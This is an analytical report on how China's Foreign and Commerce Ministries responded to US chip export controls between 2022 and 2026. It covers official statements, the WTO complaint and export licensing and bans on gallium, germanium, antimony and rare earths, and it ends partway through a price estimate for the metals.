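# China's official responses to US semiconductor export controls, 2022 to 2025

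## The US chip controls and the Chinese bodies that answer them

In October 2022 the United States began to restrict China's access to the most advanced semiconductors, or chips, and to the machines that make them. These export controls bar companies from sending listed goods or technology abroad, or require them to get a government licence first. Over the next three years, China's government responded by protesting publicly, filing a complaint at the World Trade Organization, imposing its own export controls on metals such as gallium and germanium, and questioning the American chip designer Nvidia about security.

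The dispute predates the 2022 rules. In 2014 China issued a plan to build a world-leading chip industry across the whole supply chain by 2030, and American firms sold China some of the machinery. US exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021, then fell to $4.2 billion by 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). These figures exclude sales through third countries.

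From 2018 Washington tightened its controls, at first mostly by adding companies such as the Chinese technology group Huawei to the Entity List. The list names foreign organisations that the US government considers involved, or at risk of becoming involved, in activities against American security or foreign policy. Anyone who wants to send controlled goods to a listed organisation needs a US licence. The restrictions applied only to organisations named on the list, and the Congressional Research Service pointed out that large Chinese firms had restructured to get around it or had never been on it. In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces these rules, extended the controls to affiliates of certain listed organisations. That November BIS (2025) suspended the extension for a year.

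### The rules from 2022 to 2026

On 7 October 2022 BIS went beyond named companies and restricted whole classes of technology across China. BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) lists the main rules. Exporters needed a licence for advanced computing chips, goods bound for Chinese supercomputers, and equipment for certain chip factories in China. These were factories making logic chips of 16 or 14 nanometres or below with non-planar transistors, DRAM memory of 18 nanometres half-pitch or less, or NAND flash storage of 128 layers or more. Licence applications for Chinese-owned factories faced a "presumption of denial", while BIS would judge those for factories owned by multinationals case by case. American citizens and companies also needed a licence to help such factories make chips.

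A companion rule announced that day covered governments that delay US checks on foreign buyers. US officials visit these buyers to confirm that goods are where they should be, and they need the host government's cooperation. BIS announced that it would put a buyer on a warning list, the Unverified List, if the host government stalled a check for 60 days. After another 60 days, BIS could begin moving the buyer to the Entity List.

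The update of 17 October 2023 closed a gap in the chip limits. Nvidia had designed chips for China that fell just below the 2022 thresholds, which counted both a chip's performance and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. According to BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), the agency dropped the data-exchange test, kept the performance limit and added a limit on "performance density", roughly a chip's computing power relative to its area. A chip that exceeded either limit needed a licence. Nvidia later designed the H20, the chip at the centre of the 2025 questioning, to fit under these limits. BIS also required a licence for sales of controlled chips worldwide to companies with headquarters in China. Shipments to more than 40 further countries would need licences too, because of the risk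 that buyers there would resell to China, according to a public information page that BIS (2022) opened the previous autumn and later updated.

On 2 December 2024 BIS again tightened controls on chip manufacturing. It added controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment, three types of software tool, and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) reports 140 additions to the Entity List. China's Commerce Ministry counted 136 Chinese entities, according to *China condemns new U.S. semiconductor export controls* by the state broadcaster CGTN. The two figures are consistent if four of the additions were outside China.

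The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 was the most ambitious of the series and the shortest-lived. It would have required licences for advanced AI chips almost everywhere, with countries sorted into three tiers. The United States and 18 partners were largely exempt. Most other countries could buy chips up to a cap, or through data centres that BIS had approved in advance. China, Russia and North Korea faced a presumption of denial. Companies had until 15 May to comply, according to the law firm Jones Day's *New Export Control Rule Regulates Global Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). On 13 May the new administration told its enforcement officers to ignore the rule. BIS objected in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have stifled innovation and downgraded dozens of friendly countries to "second-tier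 status". It stopped enforcement in May 2025 but did not formally remove most of the rule's text from its regulations until November 2026.

On the same day in May 2025 BIS issued guidance on Chinese-made AI chips, naming Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) rests on an existing ban on dealing in goods that one knows to be connected with an export violation. BIS presumed that Huawei's chips were such goods, and warned that anyone who used them without authorisation, in the United States or abroad, risked fines, loss of export privileges or prison. It exempted buyers who only wanted to take a chip apart and test it. The wording of the announcement mattered to what followed, and BIS had already updated its press release by 16 May, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025).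 In the updated version, BIS alerts industry to "the risks of using" the chips.

Since then the US has both loosened and tightened its controls. In January 2026 BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips bound for China, including Nvidia's H200, if certain conditions are met. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes these conditions in *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). On 16 November 2026 BIS filed a rule to curb Chinese firms' remote access to rented chips. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs* that these firms had been free to rent Nvidia's best chips by the hour in countries such as Thailand and Malaysia.

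The new rule took effect on 19 November. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of computing power. Data centres that already serve such customers above that level have 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS also imposed a general licence requirement on advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but excluded qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States.

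### How a US rule reaches goods made abroad

Many of the controlled goods never pass through the United States. The US government still claims the right to require a licence when, for example, a company ships a machine from one Asian country to another or a foreign factory sends a chip to a Chinese designer. Chinese officials call this "long-arm jurisdiction".

A product of US origin stays under US export rules wherever it travels, as BIS's *Reexports and exports from abroad* explains. A foreign-made product can come under the same rules if it contains more than a set share of controlled American content, which lawyers call the de minimis rule. The foreign direct product rule requires no American content. Under that rule, a product can need a US licence if a foreign factory used certain American technology, software or equipment to make it. Akin Gump's *US Government Clarifies, Reorganizes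 and Renames Descriptions of How Foreign Produced Items* explains the difference between the two rules.

Suppose a factory outside the United States makes silicon wafers on American machines of a type the rule specifies. It sells the wafers to a second foreign company to be made into finished chips, knowing that a Chinese firm under the relevant part of the Entity List will buy those chips. Under the answers in BIS's *Foreign Direct Product Rules*, the factory may not ship the wafers to the second company, even if they are unfinished, until one of the two companies has a US licence. The licence is required even though no American company is a party to either sale.

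BIS applied this method to Huawei in 2020. In October 2022 it extended the method to advanced chips, supercomputers and 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. In December 2024 it added chipmaking equipment and reduced the permitted American content in that equipment to zero, so the controls cover a foreign machine with even one American chip if the seller knows the machine is going to China. In its Ascend guidance, BIS reasoned that a Chinese company designing an advanced chip had probably used American design software or a factory with American equipment, so even a chip designed, made and sold within China had probably needed a US licence at some stage. The 2023 rule on Chinese-owned firms abroad and the 2026 rule on remote access depend more on where the customer is headquartered than on where the chips are.

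China's charge accurately describes the US rules, which govern trade between non-American companies under an American statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The charge is harder to read as an objection to extraterritorial export law in general, since China has such a law too. The lawyers Sheng and Xu (2020) noted in *China's Export Control Law Formally Enacted* that China's Export Control Law also applies to foreign organisations and individuals who break it outside China, and authorises officials to investigate them and hold them liable.

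### What the US government gives as its purpose

In 2022 BIS said it wanted to restrict China's ability "to both purchase and manufacture certain high-end chips used in military applications". It argued that China used such chips to speed up military planning, commit human rights abuses through surveillance, and build advanced weapons, including weapons of mass destruction. The 2023 announcement kept this "clear focus on military applications" and named AI as the technology of concern.

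By December 2024 BIS had expanded its list of aims. Its two primary objectives were to slow China's development of advanced AI that could change warfare and to impair "the PRC's development of an indigenous semiconductor ecosystem". BIS presented the second as a security aim too, arguing that China was building its chip industry at the expense of American and allied security. But this aim targets an industry, which gives some support to the Chinese complaint that the controls hold back China's economic development as well as its army. The Congressional Research Service likewise counted sustaining America's lead in chips among the goals of US policy. BIS (2026) gave a narrower reason for the 2026 rule, to stop Chinese users from getting around the existing limits through remote computing in third countries.

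### What each Chinese body can do

The Foreign Ministry speaks for China abroad, and its spokespeople take questions at regular press briefings. Its spokesman Guo Jiakun answered a question about the remote-access rule the day after it came out, and the state news agency Xinhua reported his remarks in *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The ministry can protest quickly and on any subject, but it does not license exports or regulate companies, so another body has to carry out any threat it makes.

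The Commerce Ministry issues its own statements on US trade measures and decides whether Chinese exporters may ship dual-use items, meaning goods, technology or services with both civilian and military uses. Its authority over these exports comes from the Export Control Law, which China's cabinet first presented in draft in June 2017. The legislature passed the law on 17 October 2020, and it took effect that December. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China Issues New Export Control Law and Related Policies* (2020), the law brought the separate powers of several ministries into one national framework and gave control to a joint system of civilian and military authorities. The law predates the US chip rules of 2022, but it gave China a means of responding to them.

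The *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020), passed by the National People's Congress, defines export control broadly. In an unofficial English translation by the law firm Covington & Burling, it covers the transfer of controlled items, including their technical data, out of China, and also their provision by any Chinese citizen or organisation to a foreign one. Under Articles 21 and 22, an exporter submits truthful documents, and the authority reviews them, alone or with other departments, and approves or refuses within a statutory time limit. The Ministry of Commerce can therefore adjust pressure without a new order, by granting more licences or fewer. It can also ban exports to a country outright, as it did in December 2024 when Notice 46 prohibited sending gallium and certain other materials to the United States.

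Another clause explicitly allows China to retaliate with "reciprocal measures" against a country that abuses export controls and threatens China's national security, as the Shanghai news outlet Shine reported in *New export-control lists to protect national interests*. Chinese spokespeople also call the American rules an "abuse", a word with a legal use because a finding of abuse is one of the clause's requirements.

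Two other regulators have power over companies that do business in China. The Cyberspace Administration enforces the laws on network security and personal data. It can review a product for security risks, demand documents, and formally summon a company to explain itself (*yuetan*), which is not in itself a penalty. The State Administration for Market Regulation enforces competition law. It can investigate a company for abusing a dominant position or breaking the conditions of a merger approval, and it can impose fines. Neither body needs to mention US export controls when it opens a case, so it is difficult to establish whether a given case is a response to them.

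### Statements, orders and a company case

The evidence on China's responses comes in three forms, each with its own limits. Official statements show who objected, when, to which rule and in what words, but they are poor evidence of what China will do next. The Commerce Ministry promised "necessary measures" on 2 December 2024 and issued Notice 46 a day later, but the phrase is standard, and the Foreign Ministry used it again in November 2026. Some statements also reach English readers second-hand. Stanciuc, for example, relied on Bloomberg and Reuters for the Commerce Ministry's warning that month and noted that her outlet had not seen the original.

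Legal orders can be checked against customs data because they specify the goods, the destination and the date. The data can show whether shipments fell, but not whether an exporter stopped because the ministry refused a licence, because it was slow to decide, or because the exporter never applied. Transshipment, or sending goods through a third country, can also make a ban look more effective in the records than it was.

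The questioning of Nvidia over the H20 is only one case, but it provides the names of the company and regulator and the date of the summons, which national statistics cannot. Much of the story comes from press accounts of private official guidance to Chinese buyers, which outsiders cannot check against a published text. Washington was also changing its own licensing of the H20 in the same months, so a fall in Nvidia's Chinese sales does not by itself prove that Beijing caused it.

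## What the Foreign and Commerce Ministries said

China's first official reply to the October 2022 rules came within a day. On 8 October, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said Washington was abusing export controls "to maliciously block and suppress Chinese companies" and so keep its dominance in science and technology, according to AP's *China lashes out at latest U.S. export controls on chips* (2022). She said American companies would suffer too. Reuters quoted her as saying the United States "will only hurt and isolate itself when its actions backfire".

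The Commerce Ministry's response on 10 October was more mixed. Washington had just taken nine Chinese organisations off the Unverified List, its warning list of foreign buyers, and added 31 others. The ministry welcomed the nine removals as a sign that cooperation could produce solutions "beneficial to both". It condemned the additions and the chip rules as "scientific and technological hegemony" (Liu, 2022, *China harshly rebukes US' chip export controls*). Export Compliance Daily's *China Criticizes New US Export Controls* translates the phrase as "technological bullying", so the exact English words deserve little weight. The ministry told Washington to stop immediately but did not say what China would do if Washington refused.

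Mao returned to the subject on 14 October, when a Shenzhen television reporter asked about it. According to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on October 14, 2022*, she opposed the "overstretching of the national security concept" and warned that political curbs would destabilise supply chains and weaken the world economy, but again did not promise any measures.

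ChinaTalk's *China Responds to Chip Export Controls*, a newsletter article from the following week, called the response "surprisingly muted" and attributed this partly to the Communist Party's national congress, when nobody in China had an interest in highlighting a setback to one of the Party's core goals. It added that a stronger response could still follow, since state media had not begun their campaign against the January 2021 US import ban on Xinjiang goods until that April. The timing explanation is plausible but hard to test on one case. All three ministry statements came before the congress opened on 16 October, though officials may well have been cautious in the run-up. The Commerce Ministry may also have held back because it wanted more removals like the nine it credited to joint work with Washington.

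### Harder words from 2023 to 2026

When Washington tightened the rules a year later, China's response no longer included anything conciliatory. On 18 October 2023 the Commerce Ministry accused the United States of "unilateral bullying" and said American chip companies had "suffered huge losses". *MOC slams new chip restrictions by US* (Wang, 2023) reports that it also promised to take "all necessary measures" to protect China's rights and interests. On 2 December 2024 the ministry used nearly the same text, and added that Washington was "saying one thing and doing another" and that the new controls were "typical economic coercion". iChongqing's *China Firmly Opposes U.S. Semiconductor Export Control Measures* gives the closing promise of the 2024 statement as "necessary measures", without the word "all".

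The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 restricted sales to most of the world, which gave both ministries a wider audience. On 13 January the Commerce Ministry said the rule obstructed third parties' normal trade with China. It also pointed out that American technology companies had asked the Biden administration to stop, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes US restrictions on AI exports* (2025), and again promised "necessary measures". The next day the Foreign Ministry's Guo Jiakun appealed directly to poorer countries. He said AI should not become "a game for the rich countries and the wealthy", according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on January 14, 2025*. He also said the real purpose of sorting countries into tiers was to deny developing countries scientific progress, and promised "firm measures".

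The sharpest change came in May 2025, over the US guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips. The Commerce Ministry spoke three times within a week:

- On 15 May its spokeswoman He Yongqian described the guidance as "unilateral bullying" and promised firm measures, according to Zhong (2025), in *US curbs on Chinese chips slammed*.
- On 19 May, after Washington had reworded its announcement, the ministry said the new version was still discriminatory and undercut that month's trade talks, as Li (2025), in *China Urges U.S. to Stop Undercutting Trade Talks with AI Chip Guidance*, reported.
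- On 21 May it warned that anyone "implementing or assisting in the enforcement" of the US measures risked breaking Chinese law, including the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, and would be liable for it. The translation is from Wang (2025), in *China urges US to rectify restrictions on advanced Chinese chips*.

The US Commerce Department had softened its wording before China issued the legal warning. It had deleted its statement that using the chips "anywhere in the world" broke American rules but kept the guidance itself, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Threatens Legal Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance* (2025).

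The earlier statements were addressed to Washington, but this one also warned companies and was backed by the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. Geopolitechs' *China Invokes its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Chip War* explains that Article 12 of the law forbids anyone to carry out, or help carry out, discriminatory foreign restrictions on Chinese citizens or organisations. Those harmed can sue in Chinese courts for compensation and an order to stop. Rules issued in March 2025 also let government departments summon offenders and order them to change course. If a data-centre company dropped a planned purchase of Ascend chips because its lawyers feared American penalties, Huawei could argue that the company had helped carry out the US guidance. If the company went ahead with the purchase, it could face fines or prosecution in the United States.

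It is unclear how real that danger is. The law does not define "assisting", and a company can say it cancelled for business reasons. Geopolitechs found only one publicly known case under Article 12. In that case, a European client withheld nearly 100 million yuan from a Chinese builder of offshore equipment after the US Treasury sanctioned the builder. The builder sued in China, and the client eventually obtained a Treasury licence and paid. The case shows that a Chinese court will apply the article to an unpaid bill, but a company that had merely avoided a product would be harder to pursue.

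The official statements did not keep getting harsher. On 29 August 2025 Washington withdrew standing permissions that had let Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix plants in China receive American equipment without individual licences. In its response, published on its English website, the Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) "expresses opposition" and promises "necessary measures", but gives no warning to companies.

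The two ministries responded to the remote-access rule on 17 November 2026 with different degrees of force. At the regular briefing, Guo spoke only of "necessary measures". The Commerce Ministry's statement that evening said China would take countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", as translated in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The earlier promises had stated no condition. For "countermeasures", the Chinese text in 每经网's *商务部新闻发言人就美商务部发布限制远程获取先进半导体相关措施答记者问* (2026) uses *fanzhi cuoshi*, the ordinary term for an act of retaliation.

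China also changed what it said it would defend. Earlier statements referred to "legitimate rights and interests", usually those of companies, whereas this one referred to national "sovereignty, security and development interests". By alleging abuse and invoking national security, the statement touched on both conditions of the retaliation clause in China's Export Control Law, though it did not cite the clause. China also left room for negotiation, saying it hoped Washington would return to consultation and complaining that the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed. As Stanciuc pointed out, Xi Jinping and Donald Trump were due to meet within days, so the threat may have been partly a bargaining position.

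### Testing the recurring arguments

China's objection that the United States stretches national security too far is largely a dispute about definitions. The United States says that advanced chips serve China's military, but its 2018 export control statute also treats American leadership in science, technology and manufacturing as a requirement of national security. China quoted that passage in its complaint to the World Trade Organization (WTO), *Solicitud de celebración de consultas presentada por China* (2022). It also quoted a September 2022 speech in which Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, argued for keeping as wide a lead as possible in advanced chips, rather than staying only somewhat ahead as before. China is therefore right that the American concept extends well beyond weapons. Whether it extends too far is a political judgement, and a government could reasonably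 regard a rival's general computing power as a security matter.

The claim of harm to American companies is easier to support. China accounted for 29% of global chip sales in 2023, according to SIA (2024), the American chipmakers' trade association. But that share includes many simple chips that the controls do not cover, and the ministry gave no figure for the "huge losses" it alleged. Lost sales also do not rebut the argument that the controls are justified on security grounds. The statements of October 2023 and December 2024 contain no example of supply chain disruption, such as a factory that stopped or a product that ran short. In the December 2024 statement, China accused Washington of threatening the stability of global supply chains, one day before China itself barred the export of several materials to the United States.

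Complaints that the United States was interfering with third countries became more prominent from January 2025. RTHK (2025), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, reported that the Commerce Ministry responded to the Ascend guidance by accusing the United States of depriving other countries of their right to develop advanced chips and AI. Washington defends its controls as a way to stop diversion, and even Xinhua's report on the 2026 rule gives the American reason, a high risk that sellers would illegally divert chips to China through the five countries named. The next US administration made a complaint similar to China's when it withdrew the AI diffusion rule, but the 2026 rule put licence requirements back on some of the same countries.

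### The complaint at the World Trade Organization

On 12 December 2022, China filed a WTO dispute (DS615) accusing the United States of abusing export controls. The Commerce Ministry described legal action as "a necessary way to address our concerns", according to *China starts WTO dispute against U.S. chip export curbs*. China first requested consultations with the United States, as WTO rules require. If consultations fail within 60 days, the complaining country may ask for a panel to rule.

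The two main claims rest on the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's core treaty on goods. Article I requires a member that gives one country a trade advantage to give the same advantage to all members. China argued that exporters face licence rules when selling to China that they do not face when selling similar goods elsewhere. Article XI forbids most limits on exports other than duties and taxes, and China argued that this ban covers the licence requirements.

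China also objected to how Washington had made and applied the rules. It said US officials had told some chip companies to stop exports before publishing the rule, and cited Nvidia's disclosure of a new licence requirement in August 2022. It complained that a US committee can add a company to the Entity List by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. China counted about 2,800 items under US control, compared with about 1,800 under international agreements, though a longer list does not by itself show abuse. It made further claims about investment, patents and services.

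China's WTO complaint does not have to point to a particular blocked sale, because a member may challenge a rule as such, according to *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Jaffe, 2026). China expanded the complaint in February and September 2023 and on 10 January 2025. It also used the WTO's ordinary meetings, asking the United States, Japan and the Netherlands in April 2023 to confirm a reported agreement to curb chip exports, according to the Taipei Times (2023).

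The United States agreed in January 2023 to talk, but said that national security questions are "political matters not susceptible to review" by the WTO. It relied on Article XXI of the GATT, which lets members protect their essential security interests, and held that each member decides for itself what that requires. A spokesman for the US Trade Representative had already said that the WTO was "not the appropriate forum", according to TechNode's *China seeks shelter from WTO against US chip sanctions* (2022). When Taiwan asked to join the consultations, the US ambassador accepted but restated the reservation in a letter (Pagán, 2023). Washington refused a similar request from Russia, citing the invasion of Ukraine.

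WTO panels have read the Article XXI exception more narrowly than Washington does. According to Kim (2025), they confine it to responses to war or a complete severance of diplomatic, trade and political relations, which would be hard to show between two countries that trade as much as China and the United States. Another clause of the article covers goods supplied to a military establishment, which is closer to how Washington describes the chips.

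Jaffe considers the merits "a surprisingly close call". The Article I claim has almost no precedent. Czechoslovakia challenged American export licences in 1949 and lost by 17 votes to one, after the other members declined to examine Article I and decided on security grounds alone. Disputes over Article XI have been more common. When the United States, the European Union and Japan challenged China's own limits on rare earth exports, they did not invoke Article I.

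Even a clear win would probably not bind the United States. A losing country can appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members because the United States blocks all appointments. It did so for the 100th time in September 2026, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*. In February it had used the vacancy to its advantage by appealing to the empty body against a panel ruling on American clean-energy tax credits, in another case that China had brought. Kanth (2026) reported in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* that the appeal came on the same day the United States blocked appointments for the 95th time. The lack of a working Appellate Body may be why China has kept adding to DS615 without pressing it to a decision. In April 2026, when Jaffe's article appeared, the case had still not gone to a panel.

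### Promises and later acts

Companies that depend on Chinese materials would like to know whether a phrase such as "necessary measures" signals that China is about to act. One way to check is to compare the Commerce Ministry's statement in each round with the next relevant step China took: an export order on a material, a WTO filing over chips, or official action against a chip company.

| Statement | Promise | Next Chinese act | Days between |
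|---|---|---|---|
| 10 October 2022 | None | WTO complaint, 12 December 2022 | 63 |
| 18 October 2023 | "All necessary measures" | Export licensing for graphite, 20 October 2023 | 2 |
| 2 December 2024 | "Necessary measures" | Notice 46, 3 December 2024 | 1 |
| 13 January 2025 | "Necessary measures" | Export licensing for tungsten and four other metals, 4 February 2025 | 22 |
| 21 May 2025 | "Resolute action" | Summons of Nvidia, 31 July 2025 | 71 |
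| 17 November 2026 | "Countermeasures", if the US persists | None reported by early December 2026 | – |

The wording for May 2025 is from Asia Business Daily's *China Warns of Legal Action for Enforcing U.S. Ban on Huawei Chips*.

China's December 2024 export order was very likely a response to the US chip rules. The gaps of one and two days between statement and action suggest that the ministry was following through on its promises, but officials can hardly draft an export order overnight. The order was probably ready, or nearly so, when the ministry made its statement, in which case both were responses to the American move. The other pairs are less clearly linked. China announced the metals licensing of February 2025 as new US tariffs took effect, so the AI diffusion rule is not the obvious cause. A different regulator summoned Nvidia, and it cited security concerns.

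The result also depends on which measures one counts, because China now takes trade measures so often that one will follow almost any statement within weeks. In October 2025, for example, the Commerce Ministry put TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to study them, on its Unreliable Entity List, a blacklist of foreign companies. The ministry's reasons included helping foreign governments suppress Chinese companies, which recalls the warning of May 2025, and military cooperation with Taiwan, which is unrelated to chip controls.

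A phrase helps predict action only if it appears more often before action than before inaction. "Necessary measures" was followed in one case by an order the next day and in another by a three-week wait, and the ministry filed its WTO complaint after a statement that included no promise of action. Six rounds would be too few to establish a pattern even if the wording varied more. The conditional threat of November 2026 may be more informative because it is unusual, but it is the only one, and the American rule took effect two days later. There appears to be no published systematic study comparing these statements with later actions. A study would also need to account for orders that were not announced in any statement, such as the licensing China imposed on gallium and germanium in July 2023, almost nine months after the first round of US chip rules and more than three months before the second.

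## Restrictions on gallium, germanium and other materials

The world uses less than a thousand tonnes of gallium a year, but some electronics depend on it. Manufacturers combine it with arsenic or nitrogen to make semiconductors that outperform silicon in phone radios, radar, lasers and power electronics. Germanium goes into optical fibre and infrared lenses. Antimony, which China restricted later, is used in batteries, flame retardants and chips.

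China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium (metal extracted from ore rather than recycled), according to Dair's *Gallium*, a US Geological Survey summary from January 2025. Refiners recover it mainly as a by-product of processing bauxite, the ore of aluminium. Kazakhstan, Hungary and Germany stopped primary production between 2013 and 2016, and no American plant has recovered any since 1987. China is also the largest producer of germanium, but its hold is weaker because Canada, Belgium and Russia produce some too. The Geological Survey's *Quantifying Potential Effects of China’s Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* (2024) estimates that existing stocks could replace up to 58% of China's net germanium exports.

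### Licences for gallium, germanium, graphite and antimony

On 3 July 2023 the Commerce Ministry and China's customs administration issued Announcement 23, which required exporters of certain gallium and germanium products to hold a licence from 1 August. The International Energy Agency's *Announcement on the Implementation of Export Control of Items Related to Gallium* lists 14 products. Eight contain gallium, including the metal itself, gallium arsenide and gallium nitride. The other six are forms of germanium, such as ingots and germanium dioxide. According to China Justice Observer's *China Imposes Export Controls on Gallium and Germanium* (2023), exporters apply through their provincial commerce department and the ministry in Beijing decides. They must also disclose who will use the material and for what.

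Announcement 23 did not ban sales to any country. Chinese gallium exports fell for the rest of 2023, then recovered in 2024 as the ministry granted licences. The effect on stockpiles lasted longer. According to Dair, companies outside China found it hard to rebuild their reserves because each export needed a committed end user.

The ministry then extended export licensing to other materials. On 20 October 2023, three days after Washington tightened its chip rules, it announced that certain graphite products would need export licences from 1 December. In August 2024 it announced the same requirement for antimony and some superhard materials, such as synthetic diamond, from 15 September. These orders applied to exports to all countries.

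### Notice 46 and the case for retaliation

Notice 46 of 3 December 2024 singled out the United States. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated the order in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024). It has two clauses and a paragraph on liability:

- The first clause prohibits exports of dual-use items to American military users or for military purposes. It covers dual-use items in general, so it reaches well beyond the metals.
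- Under the second, the ministry will "in principle" not permit exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, even to civilian buyers. Graphite exports face stricter checks on the user and the use.
- The liability paragraph applies to any person or organisation, in any country, that passes Chinese-origin items to an American buyer in breach of these clauses.

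The words "in principle" allow officials to make exceptions. *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem*, an analysis by Hart and Funaiole for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, calls the metals clause a presumption of denial, the term the United States uses for many of its own chip licences.

The liability paragraph also resembles the US re-export rules. If a Thai trader buys Chinese antimony under a valid licence for Thailand and resells it to a company in Texas, China claims the right to punish the trader, although no Chinese company took part in the resale. China objects to the US rules for making the same kind of claim. It would probably struggle to punish a trader with no business in China, and American law does not forbid the Texan company from buying the antimony. The original Chinese seller is easier to punish. A lawyer at White & Case told Reuters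 that Chinese authorities can prosecute sellers who do too little to identify the final user, according to BNN Bloomberg's *How U.S. buyers of critical minerals bypass China’s export ban*.

The Commerce Ministry cited national security in both Announcement 23 and Notice 46, and in Notice 46 it also cited international obligations such as non-proliferation. It did not mention the US chip rules in either order. The case that the orders were retaliation rests largely on timing, which is much stronger evidence for Notice 46. The ministry issued that order one day after Washington's new chip controls and aimed it only at the United States. A general duty to prevent proliferation does not explain the timing or the single target. No new US chip rule came shortly before Announcement 23, although the Netherlands had published its own controls on chipmaking machines three days earlier. Chipmakers need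 the metals that Announcement 23 restricted, which suggests a link to the chip dispute, but gallium's use in military radar would also give China a security reason to control it.

In the trade truce of November 2025, China suspended Notice 46's metals ban but kept its ban on sales to the US military. This further suggests that the metals ban was at least partly a bargaining tool. The inference has limits, because in the same truce Washington suspended its rule on affiliates of Entity List companies, which it had also justified on security grounds.

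Whatever prompted Announcement 23, its licensing system has also been useful to China beyond the chip dispute. In early 2026, China halted gallium and germanium shipments to Japan amid tensions over Taiwan and security, according to *China resumes gallium exports to Japan after 4-month suspension* (Nurmamat, 2026).

### The rare earth controls and the 2025 truce

China put seven rare earth elements under export control in April 2025, after President Trump announced new tariffs on most of the world. In October it widened these controls and added others on industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), a Voice of America report in Alaska Native News, treats the 2025 controls as part of the wider tariff conflict. This description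 fits the April controls well, but the October controls are harder to classify because China suspended them in a deal that also covered the US affiliates rule, which was itself an export control.

Trump and Xi reached that deal in Busan, South Korea, in late October 2025. On 9 November the Commerce Ministry suspended the second clause of Notice 46 until 27 November 2026, according to WorldECR's *China grants export exemptions for Nexperia, suspends US critical minerals ban* (2025). Announcement 23 and the other licensing orders stayed in force. American companies seeking gallium for civilian use therefore no longer faced near-certain refusal, but their suppliers still needed a licence.

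The White House described a much larger concession. According to its *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China would issue "general licenses" for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, for the benefit of American users and their suppliers. The White House said this meant "the de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023". Fortune (2025) reported that the first version of the text instead dated the controls to April 2025 and October 2022. October 2022 is when the United States issued its chip rules. China did not start licensing gallium and germanium exports until 2023.

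Geopolitechs' *General License for Rare Earths and Critical Minerals?* pointed out that China's official statement did not mention general licences. Under Chinese law, a general licence lets an approved exporter make repeated shipments of specified items to specified users for up to three years. The exporter must have an internal compliance system, a record of exports and fairly stable customers. Geopolitechs concluded that the controls remained and that China had agreed only to give eligible companies longer licences. Later evidence supports this reading. AXT, which makes gallium arsenide wafers and has operations in both countries, said in its results for the last quarter of 2025 that China had not yet approved any permits to export the wafers to the United States.

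On 24 November 2026 the Commerce Ministry extended the suspension of the metals ban from 28 November to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) noted that the ban on sales to the US military remained in force. Zhou Mi, a Chinese trade researcher, told Global Times that the extension showed "continued goodwill and flexibility". Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a think tank in Washington, stressed to Voice of America that China had not abolished its controls and had extended the suspension by only two months.

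China had already extended the suspension of its October 2025 rare earth controls to 10 January 2027, the day the trade truce was due to end. It extended the suspension for the metals even though the Commerce Ministry had threatened a week earlier to take countermeasures over the US remote-access rule.

### A forecast and the prices that followed

Before China imposed the ban, the Geological Survey had estimated how much the US economy would lose if China stopped exporting gallium and germanium altogether for a year. The 2024 study first works out how far prices outside China would rise. For gallium it uses a price elasticity of demand of −0.53, which means that a 1% rise in price reduces purchases by about half a percent. Without Chinese exports, and after producers elsewhere had increased output, the rest of the world would have 39.5% less gallium. The price would have to rise until buyers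 wanted only the remaining 60.5%:

new price ÷ old price = 0.605^(1 ÷ −0.53) ≈ 2.6

For germanium, the expected shortfall is only 5.5%, and the same method gives a price rise of 26%.

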